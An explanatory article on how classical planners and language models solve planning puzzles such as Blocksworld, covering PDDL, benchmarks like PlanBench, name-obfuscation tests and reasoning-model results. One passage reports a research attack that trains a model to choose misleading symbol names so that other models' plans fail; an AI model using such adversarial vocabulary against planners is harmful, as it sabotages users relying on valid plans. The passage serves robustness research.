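# How language models plan the steps from a given situation to a goal

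## What a planning problem consists of

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. Examples include routing packages by truck and aeroplane, and solving a puzzle in which someone pushes crates around a warehouse. For decades, people have usually tackled such problems with classical planners, programs that search explicitly through possible actions until they find a sequence that works. Large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, can also attempt these problems. A user describes the situation, the permitted actions and the goal, and the model writes out a plan as text.

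Much of the research on both kinds of system uses toy problems, most often Blocksworld. In this puzzle, blocks stand on a table or on each other, and the task is to rearrange the towers by moving one block at a time. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, admit that the puzzle has little practical significance, but say that its clarity and simplicity have made it by far the most frequent example in the planning literature since the 1960s.

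### The three-block problem

In one planning problem, block C sits on block A, and A and B sit on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. A single hand moves the blocks, one at a time. Gupta and Nau (1992), in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, credit the problem to Allen Brown and say Gerald Sussman popularized it. Researchers call it Sussman's anomaly because the two halves of the goal interfere with each other.

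A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, in the form of a list of the facts that hold. Anything missing from the list is false. The standard notation for such lists is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. As Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a PDDL description has two parts. The domain file defines the types of objects, the relations that can hold between them and the available actions; the task file names the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. For the three blocks, the core of the task file looks like this:

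```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b)
       (clear b) (clear c) (handempty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

A block is clear if nothing stands on it and the hand is not holding it.

An *action* is a permitted move. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before it, and its *effects* are the changes it makes. The usual version of Blocksworld has four actions: the hand can pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack the block it holds on another block, or unstack a block from the one beneath it. The appendix of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) contains all four in PDDL. The last amounts to this:

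```
(:action unstack
 :parameters (?x ?y)
 :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?x) (on ?x ?y))
 :effect (and (not (handempty)) (not (clear ?x))
              (not (on ?x ?y))
              (clear ?y) (holding ?x)))
```

The names with question marks are placeholders for blocks. With C and A in their place, the definition comes to this: the hand can take C off A if C is on A, C is clear and the hand is empty. Afterwards the hand holds C and A is clear, and the three facts under *not* have gone. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, write the general rule for an action *a* in a state *s* as

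$$Result(s, a) = (s \cup add(a)) \setminus del(a) \quad \text{if } pre(a) \subseteq s$$

and leave the result undefined if any precondition is missing. So one adds the new facts, strikes out the deleted ones and leaves everything else alone.

The *goal* is also a list of facts, but it need not be complete. Any state that contains all the goal facts is a *goal state*. With three blocks, the only reachable goal state is the tower A on B on C, with C on the table. If there is a fourth block D that the goal does not mention, more states qualify, because D may be on the table, on top of A, underneath C or in the hand.

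A *plan* is a sequence of actions, each allowed when its turn comes, that leads from the initial state to a goal state. Six actions solve the three-block problem:

| Step | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | C on A; A and B on the table; B and C clear; hand empty |
| 1 | unstack C from A | A and B on the table; A and B clear; hand holding C |
| 2 | put down C | A, B and C on the table; all three clear; hand empty |
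| 3 | pick up B | A and C on the table; A and C clear; hand holding B |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table; A and B clear; hand empty |
| 5 | pick up A | B on C; C on the table; B clear; hand holding A |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B; B on C; C on the table; A clear; hand empty |

A *subgoal* is an intermediate condition that a planner aims for because it helps to reach the goal. For example, "A is clear" is not part of the goal, but the hand cannot lift A until C is out of the way. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2004) uses the word *landmark* for a fact that, like this one, must be true at some point in every valid plan.

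### Finding a plan and checking one

Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements: six single towers, six pairings of a two-block tower with a lone block, and one row of three blocks on the table. Four blocks have 73 arrangements and ten have 58,941,091 (Helmert 2026, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*). These counts exclude states in which the hand holds a block. Three blocks have nine such states (three choices of the block in the hand, times three arrangements of the other two), which makes 22 states in all. For ten blocks the total exceeds 100 million.

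From the start of the three-block problem, the rules permit 142 different sequences of six actions, and exactly one of them ends at the goal. Finding that sequence without guidance may require trying a large share of the 142, while checking it requires looking up only 14 preconditions along the way and two goal facts at the end. A program that does this checking is called a *validator*, and the formal tests of planning depend on it.

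Any sequence that passes the check is a valid plan, even if it includes unnecessary actions. A plan in which the hand first picks up B and puts it straight back is still valid, with eight actions. An *optimal* plan is a valid plan of the lowest possible cost, which usually means the fewest actions. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) defines a problem's intrinsic difficulty as the length of its optimal plan. For the three blocks that length is six, which can be proved with an argument from Gupta and Nau. Every block not yet in its final position has to move at least once. All three blocks start out of position (C belongs on the table, B on C and A on B), and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to release it.

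Finding a valid plan in Blocksworld is easy. A planner can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. According to Helmert, simple algorithms find a solution in time proportional to the number of blocks. Finding a plan with the fewest moves is NP-hard, so every known method can take drastically longer as the number of blocks grows. Gupta and Nau trace the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. Suppose one block is above C and has to end up above E, while another is above E and has to end up above C. Neither can go straight to its place, so one of them must make an extra stop on the table. When many deadlocks overlap, it is hard to work out which blocks should make the extra stops so that there are as few as possible. The famous three-block problem contains no deadlock.

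Nebel and Mattmüller (2013), in *AI Planning*, treat the two tasks as different problems in planning generally, with almost no overlap between the techniques that suit each. Blocksworld is a relatively easy case. Hoffmann and Nebel point out that even the simplest general form of planning is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody expects one method to be fast on every instance. Checking a plan can also take a long time if the plan is enormous. Gupta and Nau describe a Blocksworld with a small table and blocks of different sizes in which the shortest plan for some problems is exponentially long.

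### How a classical planner searches

A classical planner can search forward or backward. Forward search starts from the initial state, applies actions whose preconditions hold, and continues from the new states until it reaches a goal state. Backward search starts from the goal and looks for an action that could come last. In the three-block problem, the last action could be stacking A on B. For this action to complete the goal, B must already be on C, B must be clear and the hand must be holding A. Those three facts become the new subgoal, and the search continues backward until it reaches a subgoal that the initial state satisfies.

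Helmert and Röger (2025) stress in *Planning and Optimization* that forward and backward search are asymmetric. A forward step leads from one state to one state, whereas a subgoal in backward search is a partial description that covers every state that fits it. This lets the planner handle many states at once, but some subgoals describe situations that can never arise. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* discusses this problem in its section on regression planning, another name for backward search. For example, if the last action was stacking B on C, then just before it A was on B while the hand was holding B. That is impossible because the hand lifts only clear blocks, but the definition of *stack* does not rule it out.

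In both directions there are usually too many possibilities to try them all, so planners use a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of the distance to the goal. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, FF, searches forward and gets its estimate by solving an easier problem in which actions add facts but never delete any. The hand then still counts as empty after it has taken hold of C, so it doesn't need to put C down, and the three-block problem takes five actions instead of six. FF computes this estimate for each state it meets and prefers states with lower estimates. The estimate can be wrong about which moves help. If the hand starts by picking up B, the estimate drops to four, although the real distance to the goal has risen from six actions to seven. FF therefore combines the estimate with systematic search, cuts off branches where it has apparently achieved part of the goal too early, and falls back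 on a complete search if the first method fails.

### How a language model answers

A language model receives the same problem as text. In *PlanBench*, a collection of planning tests for language models, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) state the rules in plain English ("I can only pick up or unstack a block if my hand is empty"), then give the initial facts and the goal. The prompt ends with "My plan is as follows", and the model continues from there. Corrêa and colleagues put the PDDL files directly into the prompt.

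The model produces its answer one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far:

$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The software chooses a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Within the network, a mechanism called *attention* carries information between tokens. At each position, the network assigns weights to positions in the text and mixes in what it has computed there, in proportion to the weights. In the usual text-generating models, the weights cover only the current position and earlier ones, so the network processes "C is on A" without access to a goal that comes later in the prompt. When it produces the first action of a plan, the later actions do not exist yet, so any foresight in that action must come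 from computation inside the network or from text already written.

A bare plan also lists only the actions and omits the states in the right-hand column of the table. To continue the plan correctly, the network has to infer those states from the text, for example that C is on the table and clear by the time the hand brings B.

Many models write out reasoning, called chain of thought or reasoning tokens, before the final answer. Every later token can attend to this text, so the model can use it as scratch paper to record a state, test an action against it, and abandon an attempt that fails. One prompt in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* demonstrates a strict form of this, in which every step gives the current state, the action, why its preconditions hold, and the resulting state.

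*Next-token training* is one of two kinds of training that shape what a model writes. The network receives existing text and, at each position, predicts the next token from the correct text before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the actual next token more probable, by minimising $-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. When the text contains a plan, the network is therefore trained to predict each step with all the earlier steps already correct.

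In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes whole answers, and a grader gives each one a number called the reward. The training procedure then makes answers with high rewards more probable. For a planning problem, the grader can be a validator that gives a reward only if the plan is valid and gives none for individual steps.

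## Tests with formal planning puzzles

Researchers can use a validator to grade a model in a test as well as to reward it during training. In a formal planning test, they generate a set of problems, give each one to the model as text and check its answers with the validator. The usual score is *coverage*, the number of problems for which the model found a valid plan.

Validators matter because plausible plans are easy to write. Early claims that language models could plan were often based on their answers to everyday requests, such as requests for wedding plans or recipes. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* points out that nobody executes these plans exactly as written, so human readers tend to assume they would work.

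### How a test works

PlanBench is a widely used example. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a program that generates random initial states and goals in PDDL, and a translator that turns them into English by filling in a fixed sentence for each fact. The prompt contains the rules and the new problem, and usually also an example problem with a correct plan. Researchers call a prompt with one example *one-shot* and a prompt with none *zero-shot*. After the model answers, the software converts each line back into a PDDL action and runs the validator. If the software can't find a plan in the answer, the answer counts as wrong.

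In one published example, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 took yellow off orange and put it down, then unnecessarily took red off blue and put it down, and finally stacked orange on red. PlanBench counts this six-action plan as correct, although four actions would be enough. A separate PlanBench test requires an optimal plan.

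A model can score well without doing much planning if its training data included the test problems. Researchers call this *contamination*, and it can happen because benchmark problems end up on the internet, often with their solutions. It is easy to remedy in this field because the generator can produce new problems for every study and the validator can check plans without an answer key.

New problems don't remove general familiarity, though. A model has read a great deal about people picking things up and stacking them, and the names in a Blocksworld problem connect it to all of that. So researchers also use *obfuscation*: they replace the meaningful names with arbitrary ones and leave the structure alone. Drew McDermott introduced disguised domains at the International Planning Competition in 1998, to check that the competing planners really worked on any domain. PlanBench has a disguised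 version called Mystery Blocksworld, in which "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings. There, the unstack action from the three-block problem might look like this:

```
(:action k7q
 :parameters (?x ?y)
 :precondition (and (w3m) (zt8 ?x) (b5d ?x ?y))
 :effect (and (not (w3m)) (not (zt8 ?x))
              (not (b5d ?x ?y))
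              (zt8 ?y) (r9f ?x)))
```

The states, actions and valid plans in a renamed puzzle correspond exactly to those in the original. A classical planner treats every name as an arbitrary symbol, so renaming does not affect its score. Planners are therefore a good control for the renaming experiments, as well as a measure of how hard the problems are.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

The group behind PlanBench, led by the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University, tested several OpenAI models on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. With one example in the prompt, the models solved this many:

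| Model | Normal names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| InstructGPT-3 | 41 | 14 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 26 | 12 |

Without the example, GPT-4 solved 210 problems with normal names, one with misleading words and none with random strings. The group also gave 50 people one problem each from the same 600, with normal names, and 39 people solved theirs.

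The researchers tried several ways to help the models. When they had GPT-4 write out the current state and justify each action, it solved 214 problems with normal names and 54 with misleading words. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems raised its score to 122. Replacing the English description with PDDL lowered GPT-4's zero-shot score from 210 to 106.

### The retrieval argument

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati attributed these failures to the way language models generate text, which he called "universal approximate retrieval". On this view, a model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word from what it learned in training, rather than looking up exact stored text as a database does.

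Training text contains many descriptions of people lifting and stacking objects, so a model can often produce a correct Blocksworld plan because the plan resembles that text. But the prompt also states the complete rules, so a system that constructed its plan from them would have all the information it needs, whatever names the puzzle uses. Changing the names removes the resemblance but not the rules, and it lowered GPT-4's score from 210 to 1. GPT-4's successes therefore probably came from the resemblance.

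In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 the disguised problems together with a translation of the strange names back into the normal ones. A model that could both translate and plan should do nearly as well as with the normal names, but GPT-4 solved 10% of the problems.

These experiments show that GPT-4 depended on the names, but it is less clear why. A model that constructs plans badly might also need familiar names, because they make it easier to track which facts each action requires and changes. GPT-4 was already poor at this with normal names. In another PlanBench test, it correctly gave the state resulting from a sequence of actions in 191 of 600 cases. The human baseline doesn't explain this dependence either, since it covers only the normal version, and people would presumably find "feast" and "harmony" harder too.

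If the retrieval argument was right, scores on disguised problems should stay near zero, however well models did on normal ones. This was true for two years. By September 2024, the best conventional model in the comparison by Valmeekam and colleagues, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the normal problems, but no conventional model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld.

### o1 and the first reasoning models

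OpenAI released o1-preview that same month, and it did much better than earlier models. It solved 97.8% of the normal Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the Mystery ones. The model writes a long private chain of thought before it answers, and Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had trained it to do this by reinforcement learning.

The Mystery vocabulary had been public for some time, so o1-preview may have seen it in training (contamination). Kambhampati's group therefore made a new version with random strings, and o1-preview solved 37.3% of those problems. This was lower than its score on the Mystery version, but far above the zeroes of earlier models. Contamination could explain the drop, but so could the new version's use of PDDL instead of English. The group, which had argued that language models only retrieve, now described o1 as an approximate reasoner.

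"LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?" argues that o1-preview is not a good substitute for a planner. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 problems in every version and took about a quarter of a second for each. o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds on the normal problems and 111 seconds on the version that replaced words with random strings. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, while none of the conventional language models cost more than $2. It also did much worse on problems with more blocks.

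o1-preview also often failed to recognise impossible goals. The group took 100 of the problems and added a fact to each goal that made it unreachable. The model said the goal was unreachable in 27 cases, wrote a full plan anyway in 54, and returned an empty plan in the other 19. Two years later, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) found a similar problem in tests on five domains. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable problems when it had to give a complete plan at once, but across all setups the models recognised unsolvable problems in fewer than 10% of attempts. The study tested only four models, including the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so this may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

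### Newer models against classical planners

With normal names, o1-preview had nearly exhausted PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems. Corrêa and colleagues, in the 2026 revision of their paper, used a much harder set from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Besides Blocksworld, these are:

- Childsnack: make sandwiches for children, some of whom have allergies, and serve them.
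- Floortile: robots paint a pattern on floor tiles.
- Miconic: an elevator takes passengers to their floors.
- Rovers: planetary rovers collect samples, take pictures and send back data.
- Sokoban: push boxes onto marked squares.
- Spanner: collect spanners and use them to tighten nuts at a gate.
- Transport: vehicles deliver packages across a road network.

Each domain has 45 newly generated problems, with the same range of sizes as in the competition. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench's standard set, and some plans have more than 1,000 actions.

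Besides the PDDL files, each prompt contained a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. The examples therefore showed the model what a plan looks like but not how to solve the domain in question. Every model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. Any valid plan counted, however long. Out of 360 problems, the planners and models solved:

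| System | Normal names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition, so the comparison is with strong planners. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is only 11 problems, however, and it comes from very uneven results across the domains:

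| Domain (45 problems each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, normal names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | Best of the three planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack | 44 | 40 | 31 |
| Floortile | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Spanner | 45 | 44 | 38 |
| Transport | 30 | 34 | 33 |
| Miconic | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Rovers | 16 | 15 | 34 |

The planners outperform the language models clearly in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban, and narrowly in Transport with normal names. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions many times, as in Childsnack and Spanner.

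The last column adds up to 253, so someone who knew in advance which of the three planners suits each domain would beat Gemini 3.1 Pro with planners alone. This comparison is somewhat unfair because it chooses the planner after seeing the results, but it suggests that Gemini is roughly level with the best planners rather than ahead of them. Even so, Gemini solved far more of these problems than GPT-3.5, which solved none, or GPT-4.1, from 2025, which solved 20.

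The planners achieve their scores with far less computation. They run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that energy use differs by several orders of magnitude. Anyone who already has a problem in PDDL would normally start with a planner.

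### Did the newer models recognise the puzzles?

When random strings replaced the names in the problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its score, while GPT-5 lost 26% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 41%. Gemini's result seems to contradict the retrieval argument, because no text contains the plan for a newly generated problem with random names.

The model might still use a weaker form of retrieval, in which it recognises the disguised puzzle and recalls a known method for it. Gemini shows its written reasoning, and Corrêa and colleagues found some signs of this retrieval there. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure. For example, it identified a problem about pushing things around a grid as Sokoban, although every name in it was a random string. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

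When the problems were disguised with random strings, Gemini solved 134 instead of 141 in the four domains that it did not identify, and 97 instead of 104 in the four that it recognised, a drop of seven in each group. If its disguised scores depended mainly on recognition, it should have done much worse in the domains that it did not identify. Results for individual domains vary too much for finer comparisons. In Transport, for example, Gemini solved four *more* problems with random strings, probably by chance, since it had only one attempt at each. The written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because a model could draw on familiar material without naming it. Even so, recall of known puzzles is unlikely to explain most of the result.

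In Blocksworld, the written reasoning often follows the simple strategy of putting every block on the table first. The model may well have learned this strategy from its training text, but to produce a valid plan it still has to apply the strategy correctly to the particular blocks in the puzzle. This is quite different from what the retrieval argument originally described, and most people would solve the puzzle the same way.

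Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more reasoning for the disguised problems, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens, and still solved slightly fewer.

### Why another renaming study found a large drop

Debnath and colleagues reported in October 2026 that language models plan much worse when the names in a problem are replaced with meaningless tokens. They tested this on 40 small Blocksworld problems, replacing a growing share of the predicate and action names and changing nothing else.

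| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

On the 40 problems, the total fell from 27 plans to 16, and the 95% confidence intervals for those two counts overlap slightly. The overall decline is probably real, but the differences between neighbouring rows are too small to interpret. The model increasingly wrote malformed actions and actions whose preconditions did not hold, but it never refused to answer.

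Debnath and colleagues' results conflict less with those of Corrêa and colleagues than they seem to. Debnath and colleagues tested only Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 Alibaba model with no separate reasoning stage. They limited its output to 2,048 tokens and gave it no worked examples. More importantly, they told the model to reason through the states but return only the actions, and their validator rejected any answer with a line that was not an action, so the model had practically nowhere to write down its reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro could use up to 32 times as many tokens for reasoning alone.

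The table from Corrêa and colleagues fits this explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, the only two models in it without a reasoning stage, are also the only ones that solved no disguised problems. They differ from the others in age and training as well, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning, but it is consistent with the jump from GPT-4 to o1.

Qwen still scored 40% with every name replaced, whereas GPT-4 had scored almost nothing in 2023. Qwen's problems were probably easier. In the Blocksworld collection that Debnath and colleagues generated, the solved problems have a median optimal length of four actions, and in 15 of 126 the goal already holds at the start.

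In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 600 Mystery Blocksworld problems as a comparison for their own system, which hands the search to a classical planner. GLM-5 solved 82.0%, Claude 4.6 60.5%, DeepSeek-R1 43.3%, GPT-5.2 6.2% and GPT-4o none. These results are another hint that settings matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 more likely ran with little or no written reasoning than fell so far behind o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024 that solved 52.8%. The high scores also need some caution, because the Mystery problems have been on the internet for years.

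### Names chosen to mislead

Names that suggest the wrong meaning can also make a model's plans fail. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to choose new names for use in planning problems and rewarded it when another model's plan failed. In Blocksworld without examples, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 89% of the time with normal names, 56% with random English words and 33% with the misleading names. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 92%, 44% and 40%. Both are reasoning models from 2025, so written reasoning alone did not prevent these failures.

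In a follow-up, Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the misleading names stood for. It recovered most of the meanings, even for the vocabularies it had failed to plan with. When the researchers rewrote a simple navigation task with the recovered names, the model planned well again. The results for Blocksworld were similar, although the models recovered somewhat fewer names.

So DeepSeek-R1 could interpret the vocabulary and could plan, but often failed when it had to do both at once. GPT-4, by contrast, barely benefited from being given a translation, although it still had to plan in the disguised names. When Gemini 3.1 Pro recognises Sokoban behind the random strings, it does by itself roughly what DeepSeek-R1 did only when asked.

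### Models released since mid-2026

Some of these puzzles now look easy for the strongest models of late 2026. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, 2026) tested models on four-by-four boards where numbered tiles slide into a single empty space. Some boards also had up to three blocked squares. Each model had three attempts, without tools or feedback, at each of 320 generated boards whose shortest solutions take 10 to 40 moves. A program then replayed every move.

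OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 produced valid plans in all 960 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced 808 and GPT-5.6 Sol 802, while the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna produced 576 and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 538. The weaker models rarely broke the rules. Of Sol's 158 failures, 142 were sequences of legal moves that didn't end at the goal. These failures differ from the inapplicable actions that Qwen wrote in the renaming experiment, although a sliding puzzle also has far fewer rules to break.

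The perfect scores apply only to boards with a solution in which every move brings a tile closer to its destination. Cheng and Ling chose these boards because they needed to know the length of the shortest solution for certain. Ordinary sliding puzzles often require moving a tile away from its destination temporarily, just as Blocksworld sometimes requires putting a block on the table before moving it to its final position. Cheng and Ling also did not disguise the puzzle. Even the models with perfect scores often used more moves than necessary.

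Other kinds of puzzle remain hard for the same generation of models. *MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning and planning with topological properties such as enclosure, separation and knots. GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the easy planning tasks and 18% of the hard ones. People solved almost all of the easy tasks.

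## Breaking a goal into subgoals

The text a reasoning model writes before its answer gives some idea of how it reached its plan. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a manual review of such text from a DeepSeek model and Alibaba's QwQ as they worked on Mystery Blocksworld. The models started by comparing the initial state with the goal and noting which facts conflicted. They then alternated between reasoning backward from the goal, to find the actions it required, and trying out actions to see where they led. They assembled a full sequence of actions only in about the second half of the text, where they also rebuilt it when steps conflicted and checked it before answering.

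In the three-block problem, C starts on A, with B beside them, and neither goal fact (A on B, B on C) holds yet. Working on "A on B" leads to the subgoal "A is clear", and taking C off A achieves it. A sample outline in *HyperTree Planning* (2025) expands "orange block on top of blue block" in the same way: clear the blue block, clear the orange block, then put orange on blue. The list can get long in bigger problems. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reproduces a problem for which Gemini's summarised reasoning lists seven blocks to clear away.

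This procedure closely resembles *means-ends analysis*, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built into their General Problem Solver in the late 1950s. The program finds a difference between the current state and the goal and uses a table listing which actions reduce which differences to pick an action. If the action's preconditions don't hold, they become a new subgoal, and the program applies the same steps to it. A language model has no such table and no fixed procedure, so it may omit a subgoal or pursue the subgoals in a bad order.

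### Subgoals that interfere

The three-block problem became famous because handling the two goal facts one after the other fails in either order. If the planner starts with A on B, it takes four actions to move C from A to the table and stack A on B. But B still has to go onto C, so A has to come off again. If the planner starts with B on C, it needs only two actions, because B and C are both clear. But C is still on A, so the planner has to take apart a three-block tower to reach A. The shortest plan with either start has ten actions instead of six.

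The six-action plan interleaves the two subgoals. It starts working towards "A on B" by moving C from A to the table, then completes "B on C", and finally puts A on B. One way to find this order is to add "C on the table", which the goal leaves out, and build from the bottom up, with C on the table first, then B on C, then A on B. The outline in *HyperTree Planning* also does this, listing the blocks that belong on the table before any block that goes on top of them.

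Subgoals can also be whole states instead of single facts. *Deconstructing Spatial Complexity* (2026) prompts the model to give a fixed number of intermediate arrangements between the start and the goal. In the prompt's simplest example, block B starts on block A, both blocks are on the table in the intermediate state, and A ends up on B. Some conflicts are easier to notice in a complete arrangement because it includes the position of every block.

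A model can also start with the wrong order and then revise it. Revising takes extra text but no extra moves, because nobody carries out the plan until it is finished. The method in *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) makes such revision explicit. When a step fails in a Sudoku, for example, the model specifies an earlier step to return to, and the software deletes everything after that step and inserts a short note on what went wrong.

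### Planning backward from the goal

In the three-block problem, the initial state permits two actions, while the finished tower permits only one, lifting A off B. The difference can be much greater in larger problems. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (Ren, Ichter and Majumdar, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for a bedroom at the end of a long hallway. The robot may have many ways to set out but only one way into the bedroom, so the route is easier to work out backward from the bedroom.

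Ren and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could take advantage of this. They used three kinds of problem:

- Find the shortest path between two nodes in a network of 10 or 12 nodes. In some networks the connections worked in both directions (*undirected*), and in others in only one (*directed*).
- Turn one list of numbers into another with operations such as shifting, reversing or repeating the list.
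- Solve PlanBench's Blocksworld problems with four blocks.

For backward planning, the prompt asked for the same plan in reverse order, starting at the goal. GPT-4o produced up to six candidate plans per problem, checked them itself and chose one, which a program then graded. The measure of difficulty for each direction was the number of steps a simple search program needed from that end. GPT-4o generally did better in the direction that took the search program fewer steps. But it was worse at planning backward overall, even when that direction should have been easier.

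The remedy was to *flip* the problem: swap the start and the goal, let the model plan forward, then reverse the order of the steps and replace each action with its opposite. For the three blocks, the flipped problem starts with the finished tower and ends with C on A:

| Plan for the flipped problem | Opposite action |
|---|---|
| unstack A from B | stack A on B |
| put down A | pick up A |
| unstack B from C | stack B on C |
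| put down B | pick up B |
| pick up C | put down C |
| stack C on A | unstack C from A |

Read from bottom to top, the right-hand column is the six-action plan for the original problem.

This works because every Blocksworld action has an opposite. In a directed network, a connection from node 1 to node 3 provides no way back, so the model also has to reverse every connection before it plans. Ren and colleagues did not test other problems with irreversible actions, such as making a sandwich, which would need a new set of reversed actions. In Blocksworld, goals are often incomplete, but an initial state has to be complete, so the model must first fill in the missing facts.

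These are the success rates, in percent, over 200 trials per row. In the last column, each of the six attempts randomly used either the original or the flipped problem.

| Problem | Forward | Backward | Flipped | Forward or flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected, 12 nodes | 82.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 93.5 |
| Undirected, 10 nodes | 89.5 | 78.0 | 88.0 | 96.5 |
| Undirected, 10 nodes, more connections | 90.5 | 77.0 | 91.0 | 94.5 |
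| Directed, 12 nodes | 62.5 | 29.0 | 67.0 | 80.0 |
| Directed, 10 nodes | 73.0 | 36.5 | 73.5 | 88.5 |
| Directed, 10 nodes, more connections | 69.5 | 23.5 | 64.0 | 86.5 |
| Lists: shift, repeat, cut | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Lists: shift, reverse, swap | 50.0 | 36.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Lists: repeat, cut, reverse, swap | 53.5 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 56.5 |
| Blocksworld | 39.5 | 20.5 | 34.5 | 48.5 |

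Planning only on flipped problems did about as well as forward planning. Mixing the two beat forward planning by 3 to 17.5 percentage points, excluding the list problems that GPT-4o almost always solved anyway. Part of this gain came from more varied attempts. In one Blocksworld problem, GPT-4o made the same mistake every time it planned forward, trying to move a block before unstacking it. It avoided the mistake when the problem was flipped.

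Ren and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o planned badly backward because it writes from left to right and because of biases in its training data, but they did not test either explanation. Writing from left to right does not always prevent success, since *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that left-to-right models reached perfect accuracy on planning tasks of this kind, given enough data and a suitable training objective.

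On the directed networks, the deficit may also have a simpler cause, which is the format of the prompt. The prompt lists the nodes that each node points to. To work backward, GPT-4o has to find the nodes that point to the current one, and these may be on any line. Flipping the network rewrites the list, and the large deficit disappears. The format can't be the only cause, because GPT-4o also lost 8 to 13.5 points on undirected networks, where the list is equally useful in both directions.

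Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models, so it is unclear whether they still have this weakness. The network prompt required GPT-4o to output only the path. A reasoning model could search forward for the path in its written reasoning and then copy it out in reverse, so I expect its gap to be smaller.

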